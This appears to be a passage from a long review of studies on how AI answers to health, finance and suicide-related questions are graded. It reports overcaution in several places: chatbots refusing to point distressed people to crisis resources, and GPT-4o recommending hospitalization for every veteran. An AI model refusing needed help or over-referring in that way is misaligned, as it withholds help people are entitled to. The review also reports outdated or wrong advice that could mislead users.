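HallOumi correctly labeled 51 of the 67 supported statements (sensitivity 0.761) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (specificity 0.909). Because it mislabeled supported statements more often than unsupported ones, the 47.1% figure for support was probably too low.

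Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, developed for medical screening tests. The observed rate is made up of supported statements that the classifier recognized and unsupported ones that it wrongly accepted:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

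= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 ≈ 56.7%

The corrected figure is better but much less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, whereas the uncorrected interval was only about two points wide. The correction depends heavily on the 33 statements that people judged unsupported. The estimate would have been 62% if HallOumi had recognized all 33, and 50% if it had recognized 27. Only one person judged each statement, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

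The correction applies only to statements with citations. Only about 40% of statements had support from a page cited for them when uncited factual statements were included and those HallOumi couldn't check were excluded.

HallOumi's rule for longer statements could also hide errors, because it counted a statement as supported if at least half of its factual sentences had support. For example, if a bullet point says "Offer plenty of fluids. Give ibuprofen every four hours." and the cited page supports only the advice about fluids, the whole statement passes.

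### What the physicians' criteria showed

The AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. They earned 39.3% of the points for both combined, which the researchers call the clinical score.

The AI Overviews were much better at telling people to get help. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, they referred people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. This helps explain the odd result that clinical scores were higher for high-risk questions (52.4%) than for low-risk ones (26.7%), because correct advice to go to the emergency room made up for weaker advice elsewhere. Without the criteria about seeking care, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%.

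Of 2,065 AI Overviews, 22.2% (about 458) contained an error that physicians had predicted. Of 861 AI Overviews put through HealthBench's general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed and about 57 failed. The two sets only partly overlap, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Those 458 are 13% of all the AI Overviews the researchers graded, but this is not an overall error rate, because the physicians hadn't named an accuracy error to look for in the other 1,409 answers. Any answer could also contain a mistake that no physician had thought of.

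### Did better sources mean better answers?

Agnoli and colleagues compared the clinical scores of 2,973 AI Overviews with the Overviews' grounding and with the checklist scores of the pages they cited. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

The last column gives a rough idea of what the correlations mean in practice. Take two of these AI Overviews at random and choose the one that does better on the measure in the first column. How often will it also have the higher clinical score? (The calculation assumes that both measures follow bell curves.)

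| Measure | Correlation with clinical score | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA score of cited pages | −0.05 | 48% |
| HONcode score of cited pages | 0.10 | 53% |
| Share of statements with support | 0.01 | 50% |

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The JAMA and HONcode correlations were statistically significant, so they probably aren't due to chance, but they are far too weak to be useful for choosing an answer. AI Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

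The researchers offer three possible explanations. The sources may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, the model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages, or Google may find the citations after the model has written the answer. They couldn't tell which is right. To find out, they would need to compare the same model's answers with and without search.

Another explanation is that most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and an answer can leave things out even when its sources are good and its sentences are well supported. The checklists also measure how openly a publisher describes itself. A wellness blog that names its author, shows a date and links to a policy can do well on JAMA's criteria even if its advice is poor.

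Agnoli and colleagues never measured whether the pages were accurate, so the JAMA or HONcode checklist could work reasonably well on pages and still not predict the quality of an answer that a model writes from eight of them.

The results raise doubts about one of the researchers' recommendations, that Google should have its model prefer academic and government websites. If source quality has so little connection with the clinical score, changing the sources alone may not improve the advice much, though it might make answers easier to trust and check.

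### Could the measurements have hidden a connection?

Errors in the scores could have made the correlations look weaker than they are. HallOumi, GPT-4.1 and the checklist program all make mistakes, and random mistakes push a correlation toward zero.

Random error probably didn't hide a strong correlation, though. If it accounted for half of the variation in each of the grounding and clinical scores, correcting for it would double the correlation between them from 0.01 to 0.02, and the top of the confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.10. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. For example, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was tested only on HealthBench's general criteria, while 85% of the criteria here were specific to one question.

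Some of the questions were also probably hard for Google to interpret. Their median length was 31 words, and one had 899. The researchers had joined the user's messages from each of 1,445 longer conversations into a single search. They therefore repeated the analysis with 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. The clinical score barely changed, at 39.6%, and the correlation with grounding rose only to 0.06.

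The AI Overviews' brevity probably lowered their scores somewhat, since longer ones scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.14). The 21.6% for completeness is therefore a harsh score for a search summary, but leaving out a vital warning is just as serious for a parent when the answer is meant to be short.

Agnoli and colleagues say their figures are best used for comparisons, not as absolute measures of quality. But they didn't mark the top five results against the physicians' criteria, so an important comparison with the AI Overviews is missing. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* raises the question of whether people end up with more correct information than they would without AI Overviews. Someone who opened one or two ordinary results might also have missed most of what the physicians wanted.

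### Why other audits found different problems

Two other audits of AI Overviews seem to contradict these results. Xu and colleagues found that only 11% of claims were unsupported and that AI Overviews cited more credible websites than ordinary search results did. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI Overview and the featured snippet were inconsistent with each other in about a third of the baby care and pregnancy searches where Google showed both.

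| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of searches | September 2026 | March–April 2026 | April 2025 |
| Questions | 3,611 from HealthBench | 55,393 trending searches on all subjects | 1,508 on baby care and pregnancy |
| What they checked | Statements against the pages cited for them | Claims against every page cited in the answer | AI Overviews against featured snippets |
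| Main problem found | About 43% of cited statements unsupported, after correction | 11% of claims unsupported | 32% of pairs inconsistent |

Most of the disagreement about sources disappears when the comparison is the same. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using a scale based on ratings of news sites. Reuters scored 1 and Facebook about 0.41.

| Search results included | AI Overview sources | Search results |
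|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

AI Overviews did better only when the comparison included results further down the page. Half of all first-page links went to social media, video and forum sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the AI Overviews' links. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the top five results and left out videos, so both audits found ordinary results slightly ahead.

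Averages can hide this difference from users. Someone who reads the first result will probably see a slightly more credible website than the typical source of an AI Overview, but someone who scrolls to the bottom and opens a Facebook post probably won't.

The gap in unsupported claims is harder to explain, and it is wider for health. Xu and colleagues found that only about 5% of health claims were unsupported, but the health claims they checked came from just 74 AI Overviews. They also used the looser test, which accepts support from any page cited in the answer. Their searches were popular topics of the day, while many HealthBench questions describe one patient's situation in detail.

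The choice of classifier seems to matter too. Oumi used its own classifier on AI Overviews for simple factual questions and found support for 67% of 4,876 claims, far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found with a different model. If HallOumi made mistakes there as often as it did on the health questions, the correction would raise 67% to about 86%:

(0.67 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.86

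That is close to the 89%. HallOumi's error rates may well differ for simple facts, so this calculation proves little, but it suggests that a strict classifier could account for much of the difference between those two audits. The remaining gap to 56.7% may be due more to the harder health questions.

Oumi's results also suggest that grounding is a better guide to accuracy when a question has one short answer. About 68% of the claims in correct AI Overviews had support, compared with about half in incorrect ones. Checking the cited page will reveal a wrong date if the page gives a different one, but it won't reveal that the answer left out a warning.

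Hu and colleagues measured how often Google's AI Overviews were inconsistent with its featured snippets. Three people compared the two for 322 searches where Google showed both, and counted 32.3% of the pairs as inconsistent. The figure rose to 40.7% when they compared only the text that Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader reads.

Most of these weren't direct contradictions, as only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six, gave opposite answers. In one, a woman asked whether feta was unsafe during pregnancy. The AI Overview said it could be, and the featured snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. The missing detail is whether the milk was pasteurized, since feta made from unpasteurized milk can carry bacteria that cause miscarriage.

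Another 18.7% had different numbers. Baby acne clears up in weeks or months according to one answer, and in days or a couple of weeks according to the other. The last 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the conditions or risks they mentioned. When someone asked how to "bring up" a newborn, the AI Overview was about raising the child and the snippet was about how to lift it.

The 32.3% measures how often the two answers conflict, not how often AI Overviews are wrong. When they conflict, the snippet may be the wrong one, or both may be right in different circumstances. Two answers that agree can also both be wrong. Comparing answers is still an easy way to find cases that an expert should review, because the people comparing them don't need to know which answer is correct.

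Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of AI Overviews advised talking to a medical professional. That is far below the 94.9% success rate on emergency questions, but the 11% covers all their questions, including the one about baby acne. They acknowledge that nobody has established which searches need this advice. A low overall rate could mean that Google leaves out important warnings or that it saves them for serious cases.

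### Harm that nobody records

The physicians' criteria test an answer better than a page checklist does, but they are still opinions about what would help or hurt people. Records of actual harm would be a more direct test, but almost none exist, for reasons Menczer and his co-authors explain.

A case report describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was later hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

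Health advice from sources other than chatbots usually leaves evidence to investigate. A doctor makes an entry in the patient's chart, a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement remains visible to regulators. A chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company. A user who receives false reassurance may never connect it with a later diagnosis, particularly if the answer sounded confident.

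AI Overviews may be even harder to trace than chatbot answers. Many chatbots save a user's history, but a patient who repeats a Google search to show a doctor the advice may get a different answer.

Menczer and his co-authors want people to have a right to see their own health conversations with AI systems, and independent researchers to have access to the systems. They also want companies and users to report harmful conversations, much as doctors report side effects of drugs. These records would contain sensitive medical details, so the rules would have to specify who could see them and how to protect them.

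With enough reports, researchers could compare answers that led to harm with similar answers that didn't, and see which had scored worse on JAMA, HONcode, grounding or a physician's rubric. They would need each answer's exact text, its sources and what the person did next. To estimate how often harm occurs, they would also need to know how many people saw the same advice and were not harmed.

Even a good reporting system would miss many omissions. The man who ate sodium bromide could tell his doctors where he got the idea, but a parent who waited until morning with a feverish newborn might never learn that the AI Overview should have told them to seek care that night.

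## Questions about money and personal safety

Researchers have tested AI-written answers about health far more than answers about money or personal safety. The most detailed public test of answers about money uses HealthBench's method of marking each answer against criteria that experts wrote for that question.

### Criteria from finance and law professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the data company Scale AI with 600 finance questions and 500 law questions. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions based them on their own work or on what clients ask them. All the lawyers had law degrees. The finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years of experience.

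They wrote 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 per question, each worth from −10 to +10 points. Before assigning points to a criterion, the writer had to pick one of six levels of importance. Only criteria essential to an adequate answer are worth 8 points or more. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody explains why one HealthBench criterion is worth more than another.

A second expert reviewed and edited each question and its criteria. Later, an expert who hadn't written them marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and 93.9% were marked "agree". If that rate holds for the whole test, experts would dispute nearly 1,200 criteria. Unlike in OpenAI's main check on HealthBench, experts here judged whether the criterion itself was accurate and relevant, which is better evidence of validity. But people may approve a criterion that looks reasonable without checking it closely, and this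 step can't reveal important criteria that nobody wrote.

Two experts also marked the same answers to 101 questions. They agreed 79.6% of the time according to Scale Labs, the company's benchmark site, and Cohen's kappa was 0.59. HealthBench's physicians agreed almost as often, 77.5% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.36. The kappas differ mostly because the physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, compared with roughly 50% for the PRBench experts. The model grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

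In 2025, the best models scored 51% on finance and 50% on law. By late 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led both rankings, with about 60% on finance and 61% on law. Newer models don't always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43% on law, below the much older GPT-5 at 49%. The reason isn't clear, but PRBench's formula doesn't correct for length, so models that write shorter answers may lose points for covering less.

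Searching the web didn't reliably help either. On the hardest questions, it raised o3's law score from 35% to 40% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's finance score from 27% to 21%. Akyürek and colleagues say models that did worse relied too much on outside sources and didn't give a cohesive answer. The researchers ran each comparison only once, but the problem is relevant to search engines because their answers depend on retrieved pages.

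PRBench is less informative about what ordinary people ask, because about three quarters of its finance questions are written from an expert's point of view. One is about how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a shock to government bond prices.

### What consumer experts found

The British consumer group Which? used more typical questions. In September 2025, it asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covers whether an answer includes clear warnings, such as advice to see a professional.

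In 2026, Which? tested five of the tools again with 15 questions about personal finance and slightly different criteria.

| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

The questions were different, so the lower scores don't show that the tools got worse. Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the questions Which? chooses. Google objected to the 2026 test on similar grounds, saying that 15 questions are not a representative sample.

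The 2025 score for AI Overviews is also based on only 28 of the 40 questions, because Google didn't show an overview for the other 12. Which? scaled the score up to make it comparable, but that works only if the 12 missing questions were about as hard as the rest. Which? also doesn't appear to have published how often its experts agreed with each other.

The consumer group Which? planted an error in one of its test questions, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account for tax-free saving or investing, and the annual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in more than the tax authority's rules allow.

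Checking each claim in such an answer might not reveal the problem. The answer could say that ISA investments grow tax-free and that spreading money across many companies reduces risk. Both are true and easy to support with a citation, but a reader might still pay in £5,000 too much. The rater has to check the question as well as the answer. A criterion such as "says the allowance is £20,000" would let a rater who knows nothing about British tax do this.

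Sometimes an answer's links were the harmful part. When researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that handle refunds for a fee. Which? says such companies are notorious for high charges. A rater who read only the text could miss these links.

Combining accuracy and clarity in one score can also make bad advice look better. In the 2026 test, ChatGPT got 58% for accuracy and 66% for clarity. Putting the wrong tax rates in a neat table doesn't help someone filling in a tax return, and may do more harm if it makes the rates more convincing.

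### The right answer for someone else

Many financial statements are true only in one country, for a certain period or for people in a particular situation. For example, an AI Overview might say, "Money in a UK savings account is fully protected if the balance is under £120,000."

If a bank fails, Britain's deposit protection scheme repays savers up to a limit. Which? reports that the limit rose from £85,000 to £120,000 on December 1, 2025. The limit applies to each person at each financial institution, and two brands can belong to the same institution.

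| Saver | Total savings | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with one account, December 2025 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| The same woman a month earlier | £100,000 | £85,000 | £15,000 |
| Man with £70,000 at each of two brands owned by one institution, December 2025 | £140,000 | £120,000 | £20,000 |

The statement is right for the woman in December, but would have been wrong in November. It is also wrong for the man, even though both of his accounts are under £120,000. He could lose £20,000 by relying on a sentence that a rater might have checked against a good source and marked correct.

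Rubrics for money questions therefore need to specify a country and a date. A criterion written in November 2025 that awarded points for the £85,000 limit would have penalized the correct answer on December 1. When a Which? writer asked ChatGPT about savings, it gave the old limit. In the 2026 test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024.

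The tools often assumed the wrong country too. Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who had a heart attack a year ago might not mention it, and the insurer could then refuse a claim.

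Akyürek and colleagues encouraged PRBench's writers to hint at the relevant country or state, partly so that experts would disagree less about the criteria. This makes the test fairer, but also easier than many real searches, because people often leave out where they live. A search engine may have their location anyway, so a rater needs to know what information it had.

Sometimes the best reply is to ask for more information. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google initially asked only for salary. PRBench can give credit for asking questions, stating assumptions or explaining what would change in different circumstances. If a scale measured only whether the first reply answered the question, the tools that asked would score lower than one that guessed.

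In Britain, a business generally needs authorization to recommend a particular investment to a particular person. An answer that closely fits someone's circumstances may be more useful, but it also more closely resembles regulated advice. OpenAI told Which? that ChatGPT isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser. People can't yet get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, but a review for Britain's financial regulator discussed whether they should be able to.

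Raters need instructions on how to weigh usefulness against caution. Depending on which they value more, they might prefer "Put your £20,000 into this fund" or "Speak to an adviser." An answer that explains the main choices, their costs and risks, and when to pay for advice would probably serve most people better than either.

### Grading the risk of a question

The best evidence on personal safety concerns suicide. In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and his colleagues compared chatbots' replies with clinicians' judgments of risk. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the method.

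McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions, including requests for statistics, for information about methods and for help. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five groups, from very low to very high risk. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether each reply answered it directly.

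| Risk group | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots responded as the clinicians' ratings suggested to the questions rated least and most risky, except that Gemini tended not to give harmless statistics. They were much less consistent on the questions in between. ChatGPT often answered questions about how deadly different methods are, but frequently refused to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant difference in the odds of a direct answer between low-, medium- and high-risk questions.

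These were models from late 2024, and the clinicians were a small convenience sample. Another panel might have sorted the questions differently.

Rating a question's risk is like deciding whether a topic is YMYL, because in both cases people judge how much harm could follow before they look at any particular answer. In most of Google's YMYL examples, the danger is a wrong answer, so higher risk calls for greater accuracy. But when someone asks how to die by suicide, the danger is that an accurate answer could help them do it.

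A question alone may not reveal the risk. Asking how many people die by suicide each year is normally harmless, but it could signal danger if the person has just described a plan to die. The study tested only single questions, so it can't show whether chatbots take earlier messages into account.

### When a refusal is the right response

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to newer versions of the three chatbots and to Grok and Llama in a follow-up study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They tested the models through both the public websites and the developer interfaces that other companies use to build the models into their own products. The models directly answered questions in the very-high-risk group 4.6% of the time on the public websites and 24.8% of the time through the developer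 interfaces. A good safety rating for a chatbot's website therefore may not apply to another company's app that uses the same model.

Two coders checked a sample of 300 replies and agreed on whether the reply was direct in 97.3% of cases (kappa 0.92). HealthBench's physicians agreed far less often, but the coders had an easier job because they recorded only whether a reply answered the question and did not judge how harmful it was.

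A direct reply can be dangerous or appropriate, depending on the question. If someone asks for instructions on ending their life, a direct reply could help them do it. If someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a reply that encourages them to call or text 988, the US crisis line, also counts as direct. Grok gave no direct replies to that question in 100 attempts on its public website, but it answered directly every time through the developer interface. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can also cause harm if the person gets no help.

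A good refusal can get a low rating on a helpfulness scale such as Needs Met. Someone who asks for a suicide method and gets a kind message with a crisis number hasn't received what they requested. A thoughtful rater would probably decide that the person needs help more than an answer, but another could follow the scale's wording and rate the response low.

A rater who gave full credit to every reply with a crisis referral would approve some that also gave dangerous information. In the follow-up, 67.5% of direct replies to high- and very-high-risk questions included a referral to a crisis service or mental health professional. The rater also needs to check that any number given works, because ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated one in the 2025 study.

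Models can also refer too many people for care. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran in a set of cases, regardless of urgency. A scale that always rewarded caution would give these recommendations full marks, even though needless hospitalization is costly and might discourage someone from asking for help again.

Raters could handle these cases with separate questions.

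| Question for the rater | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the reply give information that could help the person harm themselves? | Dangerous answers, even with a crisis number |
| Does it respond to the person's distress? | Cold or generic refusals |
| Does it suggest help that is urgent enough? | Missing or weak referrals |
| Does it suggest more urgent help than the situation needs? | Referring everyone to a hospital |
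| Does the service exist, and can this person use it? | Old numbers and services in another country |

Some evidence suggests that clinicians can apply a detailed rubric consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk with an agreement score of 0.77, and a model grader usually matched their shared judgment. However, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) found in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* that three older models were too lenient, rating replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than experts did. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear how much of the better result in the first came from the rubric.

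### First aid and other emergencies

A good first-aid answer may need to do more than tell someone to get help. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) tested a small AI model that gives first-aid advice offline on a phone. They wrote 41 questions with another model's help, and a medical professional reviewed the reference answers.

Four AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5. An answer that gives no advice beyond calling emergency services can get at most 2, because the person may have no signal. This limit is reasonable for someone alone in a forest, but for someone in a city with a working phone, calling an ambulance may be the most important step, and the same answer could deserve a higher grade.

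The researchers also listed 12 dangerous instructions, such as giving water to an unconscious person. An answer that includes any of them scores at most 1, so unlike on HealthBench, good advice can't make up for a dangerous mistake.

First-aid advice can also depend on the country. The test follows Australian and New Zealand guidelines, which recommend back blows and chest thrusts for choking, and counts abdominal thrusts as dangerous. British and American first-aid courses teach abdominal thrusts for choking adults, so an answer that recommends them would get 0 or 1.

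One version of the system replaced any of its own answers that it classified as unsafe with a general message about keeping the person still and watching their breathing. The number of answers that all four graders considered dangerous fell from 4 to 2, but the average score hardly changed (from 2.34 to 2.32). The replacement message could get no more than 2 points, so the system gained few points by avoiding dangerous advice.

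The four graders caught all six dangerous instructions the researchers had planted, though these covered only five of the 12 types. On real answers, each pair of graders gave the same score between 53% and 64% of the time. The medical professional scored 40 answers and ranked the systems in the same order as the graders, but one person's ratings can't show how often medical professionals would agree.

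There is little evidence on personal safety beyond suicide and first aid. Google's YMYL examples include earthquakes and tsunami evacuation routes, but there doesn't appear to be a comparable public test of AI-written answers about them. Answers about evacuation routes would be especially hard to rate later because a safe road can flood within minutes.

### Rare questions disappear in large tests

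Large health tests contain few questions about suicide or self-harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 questions from members of the public in six collections, including HealthBench. An AI model labeled each question by topic, risk, age group and other features. Two physicians reviewed the labels for 80 questions and considered 97% reasonable.

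Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 mentioned self-harm, together less than 0.7% of the total. Most of these came from posts on a medical forum. Nine of the questions about suicidal thoughts came from the newer collections, which include conversations with chatbots. About 73% of all the questions were low risk.

A chatbot that gave dangerous replies to all 109 suicide and self-harm questions and perfect replies to everything else would still score 99.4% if each question counted equally. Google's information satisfaction score can also hide serious failures on a small share of questions.

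Adding crisis questions until they match their share of real searches might not help much, because that share could be tiny. A separate score for them would be more useful, as long as it covers enough questions to be reliable.

Rajkomar and colleagues argue that we can't tell from the large tests whether models do worse on these questions. They want test developers to publish a breakdown of their questions, much as medical researchers report who took part in a trial. Some specialized tests now exist, including the suicide studies and Scale AI's DistressBench, which measures the quality of crisis support. Scale Labs lists a top score of 88%, but here too a model could get a high average and still fail someone in immediate danger.
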